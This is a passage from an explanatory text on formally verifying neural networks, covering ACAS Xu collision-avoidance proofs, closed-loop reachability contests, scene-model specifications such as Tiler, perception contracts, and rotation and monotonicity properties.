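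For photographs, the suggestion fails for a different reason. A language model does not produce a short rule that people could read and agree on, only the judgement of another network, which would need its own specification. It can still label pictures, as GPT-4 did when it helped to relabel the attacked CIFAR-10 images, and this may be a cheap way to get more labels.

The proof tools can still make AI systems safer where specifications exist. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises research on whether formal methods could do much to secure the infrastructure that AI runs on. This infrastructure includes compilers, operating systems and cryptographic code, which are largely the kinds of software that Dodds considers naturally suited to specification. Proofs about this software could help keep intruders out and ensure that the computer carries out the network's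 calculations exactly. But if the network's weights lead it to classify a fox as a cat, a fully verified computer will still produce that wrong answer.

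## What has been proved where a specification exists?

The field's standard test case is ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, a task that Hains and colleagues distinguish from image recognition. The system's designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations and stored it in a table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

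### ACAS Xu and its ten properties

Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs:

- the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- the direction θ of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

The system chooses which of the 45 networks to run based on two more quantities, the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. The chosen network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn; weak left and right turns (1.5 degrees per second); and strong left and right turns (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

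Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote down ten properties that the networks ought to have and checked them with a satisfiability solver. Two of them are shown here, with angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

| | Property 3 | Property 8 |
|---|---|---|
| In words | If an intruder straight ahead is approaching, do not answer "clear of conflict" | After "weak left", with a large vertical separation, answer "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" |
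| Distance ρ | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Direction θ | −0.06 to 0.06 | −3.14 to −2.36 |
| Heading ψ | at least 3.10 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Own speed | at least 980 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Intruder's speed | at least 960 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Output condition | "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | "weak left" or "clear of conflict" has the lowest score |
| Result | proved for all 42 networks tested | refuted for the one network tested |

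Neither property is about stability. Both compare the network's answer with what people wanted, over regions much larger than a typical perturbation ball.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties on a set of networks, for a total of 171 combinations of a property and a network. They proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. Their solver used rounded arithmetic, with safeguards that kept the errors small but did not guarantee soundness. VNN-COMP still uses the ten properties as a benchmark. Ladner and colleagues count 186 problems in it because the contest now checks the first four properties on every network.

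Of the 36 refutations, 35 were of a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. The researchers examined the counterexamples and judged the networks' behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. In effect, they gave up the property. The remaining refutation, of property 8, exposed a real error, since the network's output on the counterexample differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network.

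### Why these properties do not prove safe flight

Property 3 covers head-on encounters, but proving it does not guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a collision. The two aircraft approach each other at a combined speed of at least 1,940 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn that began at once would move the aircraft sideways by less than 30 feet in that time. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet, so no advisory can help if the aircraft are at the same altitude. The property also allows every turn, including one in the wrong direction.

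A more general limitation of these properties is that each covers only a single decision. The system issues a new advisory every second, and whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence and on how the aircraft responds. A network could give a defensible answer at every moment and still alternate between left and right until a collision occurs. Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested that future work verify that following the advisories avoids collisions.

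Closed-loop verification addresses the gap by combining the network with equations for the physical system it controls. Let s be the state of the system, here the positions, speeds and headings of both aircraft. The network N turns the state into a command, u = N(s), and the equations of motion,

ds/dt = f(s, u),

give the new state when the next decision is due. The network then runs again on that state. The specification consists of a set of starting states and a set of unsafe states, and it requires that no path lead from the first set to the second. It does not have to give the right advisory for any particular moment.

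Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this for the early ACAS Xu networks. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart. A state is unsafe if they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. To make the task as easy as they reasonably could, Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at a constant speed.

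The program worked backwards from the collisions. It divided the unsafe states into about 1.27 million boxes and, for each possible advisory, calculated where the aircraft could have been one second before. It then ran the networks to see whether they would have issued that advisory there, discarded the positions where they would not, and went back another second. To keep the number of runs finite, the program rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. If a path led all the way back to a permitted starting state, the program replayed it on the original networks without rounding.

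It found real collisions within a minute. In one, which would not have happened without the system, the intruder comes from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from its path, but the system orders a turn back into that path.

In another case, the advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as θ jumps from −π to π. The physical situation has hardly changed, since both values mean "directly behind", but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause. A stability proof could easily miss the problem, because a small ball around one of these inputs does not contain the other.

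Random testing would probably have missed many of the collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the aircraft were losing vertical separation. Most of these collisions involved a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder, whereas the backward search also found collisions at less extreme speeds.

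A proof exists for part of the speed range. When the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, the system with rounded inputs is never in an unsafe state at any of the one-second checks. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million boxes. It does not apply to the networks without rounding, although engineers could fly the rounded version. At 964 feet per second, the original networks can cause a collision.

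The experiments show that the properties proved in 2017 did not rule out an aircraft turning into an intruder's path. These networks were prototypes, and the experiments did not include the original table, so they do not show how many of the collisions result from compressing it.

### Neural network controllers in 2026

Most closed-loop tools work forwards. They enclose all the starting states in a shape, bound the network's possible commands, use the equations of motion to carry the shape to the next decision, and repeat. If the shape never touches an unsafe state, the system is safe for the period covered.

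An annual contest tests such tools. The *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, published in July 2026, gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks. One benchmark is a cruise control whose network has five layers of 20 units. The car in front suddenly brakes, and the controlled car has to keep a gap of at least a fixed distance plus the distance it covers in 1.4 seconds. All four tools proved that it does so for the next five seconds, each in about three seconds or less.

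Other benchmarks were harder. In one, a network with 12 inputs and three layers of 64 units controls a small four-rotor drone, which has to rise to a set height and be there after five seconds. The tool CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which is based on the same methods as α,β-CROWN, took almost an hour and had to divide the set of starting states into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach proved it only with the range of each starting value reduced to a hundredth of its original size.

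No tool proved or disproved the safety of the controller in a benchmark where one spacecraft approaches another, although simulations suggest that it is safe. Only CORA proved that a controller could balance a pole on a cart, and only for a reduced set of starting states. That controller makes a decision every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so a tool has to pass its set of possible states through the network 500 times, and any overestimate of that set can grow each time.

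None of the networks has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The networks in VNN-COMP can be far larger, because its tools analyse each network only once and on its own. JuliaReach and the other tools proved, refuted and left open essentially the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach had become several times faster on some of them.

A closed-loop proof depends on the physical model as well as on the network. Three of four tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range in time, while the fourth, immrax, showed that it does not. Both results can be right, because the first three modelled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and immrax modelled one that updates continuously.

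A specification can also be impossible to meet. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises aircraft to climb or descend. In its benchmark, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above an intruder, is already descending, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. The tools refuted this requirement for initial descents of 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. In the benchmark's equations, the aircraft can accelerate upwards by at most a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. If it starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second, it will be only 99.5 feet above after two seconds even at maximum upward acceleration, so no network could have met the requirement. The violation would not be a collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from coming close horizontally.

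### An exact answer for every input

In a few cases, researchers have had a complete specification, which gives the right answer for every input. The collision-avoidance table can serve as one. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, require a network to give the same advisory as the table in every situation the table lists. They used simplified, openly available versions of the system, whose tables list about 2 million situations for horizontal manoeuvres and 36 million for vertical ones.

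These numbers are small enough that Christensen and colleagues could run the networks on every entry, so they did not need a verifier. They stored the entries that a network got wrong in a small correction table, which the system consults before the network. The combined system therefore always matches the original table on the listed situations. The networks alone were right on at least 97% of them in the best designs, and the combined system took up almost a thousand times less space than the horizontal table and more than ten times less than the vertical one.

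The guarantee does not cover situations between the table's entries, and a real aircraft will nearly always be in one. An earlier version of the method used a verifier to cover the regions in between, but only for fixed speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation. The table's advice also comes from a simplified model of how aircraft meet, so a network that agrees with the table can still give bad advice. The full systems' tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones tested.

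Mathematics defines the largest number in a list, so the specification needs no table. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks use the attention mechanism of language models but have only one layer. For each network, they proved a lower limit on accuracy over all 16.8 million possible lists, rather than perfect accuracy, which most of the networks don't have.

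The simplest proof is to run the network on every list and count the right answers. That gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, but each additional number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64. The shorter proofs are based on an explanation of how the networks solve the task. The attention mechanism gives each number a weight. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the weight, and the network outputs the number with the most weight.

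One shorter proof uses the way the attention mechanism mixes its inputs. If the network is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers taken from the original list, it must also be right on the original, which leaves far fewer cases to check. The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simplified descriptions, such as "attention depends only on the size of the number", plus a limit on how wrong each description can be.

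| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only the simpler lists | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use simplified descriptions | 70.2% | 2 million |

Shorter proofs thus required more understanding of the network and established less about it. Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of similar length, the limits tended to be tighter for networks that fitted the simplified description better. A short proof with a tight limit is therefore some evidence that the researchers understand how the network works.

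The main obstacle was the part of the network that the descriptions left out. It looks like random noise and has little effect in practice, but a proof has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way. With some of the simplifications, the accuracy that could be proved fell almost to zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up, which would make the method hard to extend to large networks.

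An automatic verifier has also proved networks completely correct. In *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2024), a team mostly from Google DeepMind considered lists of up to 50 numbers in which exactly five are not zero. The network receives a smaller number of measurements, for example 30, each of which is a weighted sum of the whole list. It has to work out which five positions are not zero, and ordinary algebra then gives their values. For each position i, with list entry xᵢ and network output zᵢ, the specification is

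zᵢ > 0 if xᵢ is not zero, and zᵢ < 0 if xᵢ is zero.

There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five positions out of 50, and infinitely many values for each choice. The verifier used branch and bound, fixing one non-zero position at a time, and proved every network in the main experiments correct. In one setting, with 30 numbers and 15 measurements, a standard algorithm gave a wrong answer for some lists, while the network was provably right on all lists. The comparison slightly favours the network because its training used the fact that non-zero entries were at least 0.5, which the standard algorithm does not use. The proofs assume exact measurements, and a different set of weighted sums requires a new network and proof.

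### What made these specifications possible

All these networks have few inputs, and each input has a meaning that people can use in a specification. In the collision-avoidance networks, one input is the distance to the intruder, so "the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away" is a condition on a single number rather than on pixels. The proofs assume that the sensors have measured this distance correctly.

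The researchers also had a standard to compare the network with before they trained it. For tasks with an exact answer, the standard was usually another way of getting that answer, such as a table or a one-line program that finds the largest number. For controllers, it was a condition on positions, such as "never come within 500 feet", together with the equations of motion.

Recovering a list from its measurements is hard, but calculating the measurements from the list takes only multiplication and addition. Bunel and colleagues used this difference. Their verifier can start with every possible list, calculate the measurements that the network would receive, and check that the network recovers the original list.

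## Can a model of the scene and the camera supply the specification?

The difference in difficulty that Bunel and colleagues used also exists for pictures. Working out a camera's position from a photograph is hard enough that people train networks to do it, but calculating the photograph from the position takes only geometry, if somebody has described the scene. Yang and Rinard turned this difference into a general way of writing specifications, which they used in 2019 to bound a network's error on every image it was meant to handle.

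### Describing the world instead of the pixels

Their specification has three parts:

- a state space S, which contains every situation in which the network has to work
- an observation process g, which gives, for each state s, the set g(s) of all inputs that the network could receive in that state
- a function λ, which gives the true answer λ(s) for each state.

An input is feasible if some state in S can produce it. A network f that estimates a quantity is correct to within a tolerance t if

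|f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ t for every state s in S and every input x in g(s).

λ is usually trivial because it takes a state, whereas the oracle takes an image. If the network has to estimate a camera's distance from the middle of a road, the state already includes that distance, so λ just returns it. Nobody has to define what a road looks like in pixels, because g produces the pixels.

The definition also covers ambiguous images. If two camera positions 2 units apart produced the same image, any network would be wrong by at least 1 unit for one of them, and the specification uses the larger error.

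### Tiler

A state space usually contains infinitely many states, so nobody can check them one at a time. Yang and Rinard's algorithm, Tiler, checks them in groups:

1. Divide the state space into small cells that leave no gaps.
2. For each cell, find the lowest and highest true answers, l and u.
3. For each cell, calculate a box of images, with a range for every pixel, that contains everything the camera could see from that cell.
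4. Use a verifier to calculate a range from l′ to u′ that contains the network's output for every image in the box.
5. Take max(u′ − l, u − l′) as the error bound for the cell. The largest of these bounds applies to every feasible image.

Suppose the true offset in one cell lies between 10.0 and 10.1, and the verifier puts the network's output between 9.7 and 10.6. The worst overestimate is an output of 10.6 when the truth is 10.0, an error of 0.6. The worst underestimate is an output of 9.7 when the truth is 10.1, an error of 0.4. The error bound for this cell is the larger of the two, 0.6.

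The bound is sound because every feasible image is produced by a state in some cell. The true answer for that state is between l and u. The image lies in the same cell's box, so the network's output is between l′ and u′. The error is therefore at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′.

Step 4 is the same calculation as in a stability proof, and Yang and Rinard used an existing mixed-integer method for it. Step 5 differs from a stability proof because it compares the output with a true answer instead of with another output of the same network.

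The bound is somewhat pessimistic. Even a perfect network would get an error bound of 0.1 in the example, because the true answer varies by that much within the cell. Because the box lets every pixel vary independently, it also contains images that the camera could never take. Smaller cells reduce both effects.

Tiler can handle labels as well as quantities. It proves a cell correct if all the states in it have the same true label and that label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest possible score. A cell that crosses the boundary between two labels can never be proved correct this way.

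### The road scene

The test case was a computer-generated road with a centreline, two side lines and a black sky. A camera at a fixed height takes greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Its offset from the centreline ranges from −40 to 40 units, and its viewing angle ranges from −60° to 60°. One unit represents about 5 centimetres, so the camera is about a metre above the road and each lane is about 2.5 metres wide. The network, which has two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units, has to estimate the camera's offset and angle.

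Step 3 is easy in this scene. Each pixel in the lower half of the picture shows the point where its line of sight meets the road. As the camera moves within a cell, that point sweeps over a small patch, and the pixel's range is the range of brightness in the patch. Brightness changes only across the road, not along it, so checking a few extreme points is enough to find the range.

Cells 0.1 units wide and 0.1° high gave 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. Each tile required four optimisation problems, to find the highest and lowest outputs for each of the two variables. Solving them all took about 15 hours on 40 processors.

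| | Offset | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 80 units | 120° |
| Guaranteed maximum error | 12.66 units (15.8%) | 7.13° (5.9%) |
| Largest error observed | 9.12 units | 4.08° |

For 99% of the state space, the guaranteed offset error was below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres. That percentage weights all states equally, but a real car might spend much of its time in the remaining 1%.

The overall guarantee of 12.66 units is about 63 centimetres, a quarter of a lane, which is probably too much for steering a car. A better verifier could not lower it below 9.12 units, because the network is wrong by that much somewhere. Yang and Rinard proved that the network is correct within a tolerance, but they calculated that tolerance rather than setting it in advance as good enough for some purpose. Their map of the errors is still useful because it shows where the network needs more training.

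### The cost of another variable

Two variables describe very few scenes. Suppose the camera's height could vary too, and Tiler divided its range into 100 steps. Every existing tile would become 100 tiles. If each took as long to check as before, the same 40 processors would need:

| State variables | Tiles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Offset and angle | 960,000 | 15 hours |
| One more | 96 million | 2 months |
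| Two more | 9.6 billion | 17 years |
| Four more | 96 trillion | 170,000 years |

Six variables describe a camera's position and orientation, but the light, the weather and other traffic need more. Larger cells would reduce the number of tiles, but they loosen the bounds and can even increase the total solving time. This happened when Yang and Rinard made the cells wider than 0.2, because more ReLUs became undecided. They expected the method to suit problems with few state variables and an observation process that people can model precisely.

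### Recognising an image that the proof covers

The guarantee applies only to feasible images, but the images a network receives in use are not labeled as feasible or infeasible. Yang and Rinard knew of no practical way to decide this exactly, even for their simple road. In slides about the work, they suggest an approximate test: keep all the boxes from step 3 and check whether the new image lies in one of them. If it does not, the system warns that it has no guarantee for that image.

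The experiment used three sets of 1,000 images. The test accepted every image from the modelled scene, as it must, because the boxes cover all of them. It rejected every image with random noise added and every image of a road whose lanes were 60 units wide instead of 50. Searching all the boxes took 1.138 seconds per image, while searching only near the network's own estimate took 0.069 seconds.

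The test gets a perfect score on noisy images because the sky has exactly the same brightness in every box, so any noise in the sky puts an image outside all of them. It would also reject nearly every image from a real camera, which always adds some noise. The definition of g can include noise, since g(s) is a set of images, but the boxes would then be larger and the error bounds looser.

Some mismatches between the model and the real scene can't be detected from the image. If everything on the real road, including the lines, is a fifth larger than in the model, and the camera is also a fifth higher, the picture is identical to one from the modelled road. Any test that uses only the image therefore has to accept it. But where the model puts the camera 30 units from the centreline, the real distance is 36, and the error bound doesn't include the extra 6.

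The full search through the boxes also solves the original task without the network. If an image is feasible, the true position must lie in one of the cells whose boxes contain it, so the search returns a short list of possible positions. When the state space is small enough to tile, the network is therefore mainly a faster substitute for a lookup, much like the collision-avoidance networks that replaced a table.

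### Learned image generators

For most scenes, nobody can write the observation process by hand. *Generate and Verify* (2020) trains a second network, a decoder, to turn a state, described by a few meaningful numbers, into an image. The decoder feeds this image to the network under test, and a verifier treats the pair as one large network that maps states to answers. If the proof fails, the verifier usually returns a state, which the decoder can turn into an image that the network gets wrong.

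*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this idea to an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to imitate real images. The verifier proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway from a large region of starting positions, as long as the camera's images match the generator's. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) explain in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that the generator had two extra inputs to cover differences between images from the same position. These inputs have no physical meaning, so a proof that covers both of them from −0.8 to 0.8 does not correspond to any definite range of light or weather.

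*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) avoids the difficulty by generating only one image for each state. This makes the generator simpler, but a proof then does not cover the same position under different lighting. Akinwande and colleagues gave their generator extra inputs that represent physical quantities, such as lighting. They call the generator a world model, although it only produces the images the camera would see.

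They tested it on a simulated car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. The state is the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and they divided the possible states into 10,000 cells. As in the closed-loop proofs for aircraft, the specification is about positions. The car must stop in time, however inaccurate its distance estimates are. The similarity score in the table, where 1 would be a perfect match, compares the generator's images with simulated camera images that were not in its training data.

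| Generator | Similarity | Proved safe | Failure found | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier GAN, greyscale | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New generator, colour | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The greyscale result is a clear advance in proof technique, because the best earlier method left 38% of the cells open. The proof took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. But the complete proof is for the generator that imitates the camera badly. The proof for the better generator is unfinished, and Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of its 1,825 open cells.

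For the colour version, they also replaced the part of the car's network that estimates distances from images. The original uses attention, which is hard to verify. In ten hours, their method proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and only 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the replacement's distance estimates were off by 38 centimetres on average, compared with 17 for the attention network. At present, an engineer may have to accept less accurate vision to get a proof.

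### Cameras built from geometry

If engineers know the exact shape of what the camera will see, they can calculate the images instead of training a generator. To verify an aircraft's landing, *NNLander-VeriF* (2022) writes the geometry of a camera as extra network layers. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) also builds a map from states to images out of geometric transformations, and proves that its bounds on the map are sound.

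Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, derive the specification from a model of the scene and the camera, for flat objects such as traffic signs and runway markings. They describe a stop sign as eight polygons and calculate which pixels it fills from any camera position. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation, with a certified limit on its error. In tests with a real camera and a traffic sign, the errors stayed within that limit.

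The guarantee holds only under explicit conditions. The object must be flat, of known shape and completely in view. Positions that produce the same image must lie close together, which excludes some orientations of symmetrical signs. The real black-and-white image may differ from the calculated one only by a set amount of pixel noise. These conditions are restrictive, but an engineer can examine each one.

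More detailed scenes need a different description. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian splats, which are large numbers of coloured, partly transparent blobs that a computer can fit to photographs of a real place. Given a range of camera positions, the program calculates a range for each pixel that is certain to contain that pixel's value in every image of the blobs from those positions. This is Tiler's third step, applied to scenes with more than 750,000 blobs.

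The pixel ranges are still loose and slow to calculate. For a toy bulldozer and camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, the program divided the positions into 20 parts and took 45 minutes to produce images of 80 by 80 pixels. The colour ranges had an average width of 0.85, compared with about 0.31 estimated from sampled images. A width of 1.73 would allow every possible colour. At that speed, calculating the ranges for 960,000 cells would take about four years, not including the time to verify a network.

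### Certified camera motion

A more modest use of geometry keeps the stability specification but replaces the perturbation ball with the images that a moving camera could take. *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems* (Liu, 2023) similarly recommends, for robots, a limit on the error of a position estimate when the camera moves or the light changes, instead of stability around sampled images.

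This change strengthens the premise that the true answer stays the same. Turning the camera by one degree does not change the stop sign in front of it, so the correct label is still "stop sign". Checking whether the network is right at the starting position still requires a label. In the indoor-robot benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, for example, the required label is the one at the camera's starting position, where the networks were already known to be right.

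In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derived exact formulas for much larger camera movements than that benchmark covers, provided the scene is flat. On handwritten digits, they certified 76% of the images for sideways camera turns of up to 1°, 25% for turns of up to 5° and none for turns of up to 10°. For a set of traffic-sign networks, they could not certify any images for turns of up to 5° or shifts of up to a metre.

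They also tested a network that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify its answer for only 16% of the test images when the camera could shift by 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could turn by one degree. Training the network for stability, which nobody had done, might improve these figures considerably, but an approaching aircraft moves far more than 10 centimetres between pictures.

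For networks that estimate positions, the output condition can come from the largest error an engineer can accept. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) studies a network that marks certain points on a parked aircraft so that another program can calculate the aircraft's position. The paper converts an acceptable error in that position into joint limits on the errors of the marked points. The conversion uses a linear approximation, so the guarantee for the position is also approximate.

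### Networks that define the words

Some specifications need a concept rather than a complete scene. A carmaker might want to prove that a network never steers hard left when the road bends sharply right, but nobody can write "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues train a small network to recognise the bend from the values in one of the steering network's last layers. The verifier then checks whether any values in that layer can make the small network output "bends right" while the steering network outputs "hard left".

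They tried this on a network Audi had developed, and proved the property under two assumptions. The first was that the values in that layer stay within the range seen in the training data, which a monitor can check while the car is driving. The second, which can't be monitored, was that the small network recognises every right-hand bend. If the small network misses a fraction γ of the situations the car meets, the proof covers at most the remaining 1 − γ. They could not prove that Audi's network never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend, and suspected that it sometimes does.

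The method failed for some concepts. When Cheng and colleagues trained a small network to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes, it did little better than chance, probably because the steering network had already discarded that information.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) generalises the idea to "specification networks" that represent concepts, and suggests that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply them. A shared reference network would at least make specifications comparable between companies. But its mistakes would become part of the official standard, and every network verified against it would have to reproduce them.

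### Perception contracts

A controller rarely needs perfect information. Suppose a car must brake when the car in front is 10 metres away, and its controller brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 15 metres. At a true distance of 10 metres, any estimate below 15 is accurate enough. At 50 metres, almost any estimate is safe for the moment.

A perception contract states this kind of requirement exactly. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

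- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the controller acts on any estimate in M(x), the system stays within a chosen set of safe states.

Engineers can often prove correctness because it concerns only the controller and the physics. Conformance depends on what the network does with real images, and in practice researchers test it on data. With the contract, they know exactly what to test, which they didn't before, but their evidence that the network conforms is still statistical.

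Contracts can also reveal dangerous conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) analysed an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates, and found that conditions such as a low sun could make such a system unsafe. But a contract fitted to data can be too optimistic. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) warns that a fitted model may understate the vision system's errors, so that a verifier declares an unsafe system safe.

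Miao and colleagues used contracts to correct a car's vision while it drives. The true state is unknown during driving, so their program finds the set of states that could have produced the vision system's estimate, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. They tested this in 45 simulated situations, some in rain or fog, in which the uncorrected car had behaved unsafely. The correction kept the car safe in 33 and made journeys 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 failures to violations of conformance, which nobody had proved.

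### Does the model match the world?

All these methods prove something only about the modelled camera, so somebody still has to show that the real camera behaves like the model. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method exists for modelling the range of images that a system might meet in the real world. Akinwande and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that their generator matches the camera it replaces. They have compared it only with simulated images, so how closely it matches a real camera is unknown.

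The objection is right, but the new gap is easier to work on than the old one. An engineer can measure a road's width or a camera's height, and can photograph a stop sign from a known position and compare the picture with the calculated one.

A proof can also allow for some mismatch between real and modelled images. If they never differ by more than a certain amount per pixel, widening every pixel range in Tiler's boxes by that amount gives an error bound that holds for the real images too. This in effect adds a stability proof around every modelled image, and stability contributes to correctness here because the model supplies the true answer. The wider ranges loosen the bound and make verification take more computation. The limit on the mismatch must also hold for every image the camera will ever take, which measurements on a sample can't prove.

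Variables that nobody thought of are harder to deal with. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) assumes that a picture of a runway results from the aircraft's position, the time of day, the choice of runway and other variables "which we may not be able to define". If the model of a road leaves out wet asphalt, no tile contains it, and neither a counterexample nor the finished proof can reveal the omission.

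With this approach, nobody has to define a cat in pixels. Whoever builds a virtual scene knows whether it contains a cat, so λ is trivial. But the state space would have to include every breed, posture, hiding place and kind of light that might appear in an image, as well as all the foxes, cushions and toys that the network might misclassify as cats. Nobody has built such a model, and nobody could tile a state space with more than a handful of variables.

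## How much can partial specifications cover?

People know that a picture of a cat still shows a cat after it is tilted by five degrees, even though nobody has a complete model of the world that contains cats. Engineers can write this as a condition for a verifier to check. The condition is a partial specification, which means that every correct network meets it but some incorrect networks do too. Its usefulness depends on how many inputs it applies to and which mistakes it rules out on those inputs.

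### Rotated images

Write R(x, θ) for the image x turned by an angle θ. A network f is invariant under rotations of up to 30° at x if

f(R(x, θ)) = f(x) for every θ from −30° to 30°.

This has the same form as stability, but it covers rotated copies of the image instead of a perturbation ball. A ball would not work because rotating a digit changes some pixels from black to white, and a ball large enough to allow that contains every possible image.

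Only the angle varies here, but each pixel brightens and darkens irregularly as the digit's strokes pass over it. For this reason, *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) calls such conditions intrinsically much harder to verify than ordinary balls. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) enclose each pixel's brightness between two straight lines. Their program calculates the brightness at a few angles, fits a line below those values, and then lowers the line by as much as the brightness could dip between the sampled angles, given a limit on how fast it can change. A second line bounds the brightness from above.

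The lines fit better over a narrow range of angles, so the program splits the full range into steps. With steps of 6°, it certified 86 of the first 100 MNIST test images for rotations of up to 30°. With steps of 1°, it certified 98, all the images that the network labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10, it certified 65 of 100 photographs for rotations of up to 10°, and the network labelled 74 of the 100 correctly before any rotation. On TinyImageNet, it certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5°, with a network not trained to handle rotation. These results are proofs, whereas most of the work that *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) reviews offers only probabilistic guarantees.

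For changes such as rotation, the assumption that the true answer stays the same rests on what people know about digits rather than on the change being small. This assumption has limits, since a 6 turned by 180° is a 9, and a left-turn arrow on a traffic sign points straight ahead after a quarter turn clockwise.

A network that labels every 7 as a 1, whatever the angle, meets the invariance condition. Cohen and colleagues' figures, like certified accuracy, count only images that the network labels correctly, so they reveal this mistake on the test images but not on other images.

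### Monotonicity

For some tasks, people know the direction in which the answer should move. An estimate of a car's braking distance should never fall when the speed rises. A network is monotone in its input i if

f(x′) ≥ f(x) whenever x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ and x′ agrees with x on all the other inputs.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) calls this a global specification because the two inputs can be anywhere in the input space, not just near a test example.

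For the small network worked out by hand earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1, the proof is short. Raising x₁ never lowers either unit, and both units add to y, so y never falls. (The network is not monotone in x₂. When x₁ is 0, y equals |x₂| − 1, which falls and then rises.)

Monotonicity can extend a known answer to inputs much further away than a ball can. Suppose again that "positive" means that x₁ is above 0.5, so that the true answer, like the network's, is monotone in x₁. At (1, 0) the network correctly answers "positive". Neither the true answer nor the network's can switch back as x₁ rises, so the network is also right at (2, 0), at (100, 0) and at every other point further along that line. One labelled example and one proof of monotonicity therefore establish correctness for infinitely many inputs. They don't establish it for all inputs, since the same network wrongly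 answers "positive" at (0, 2).

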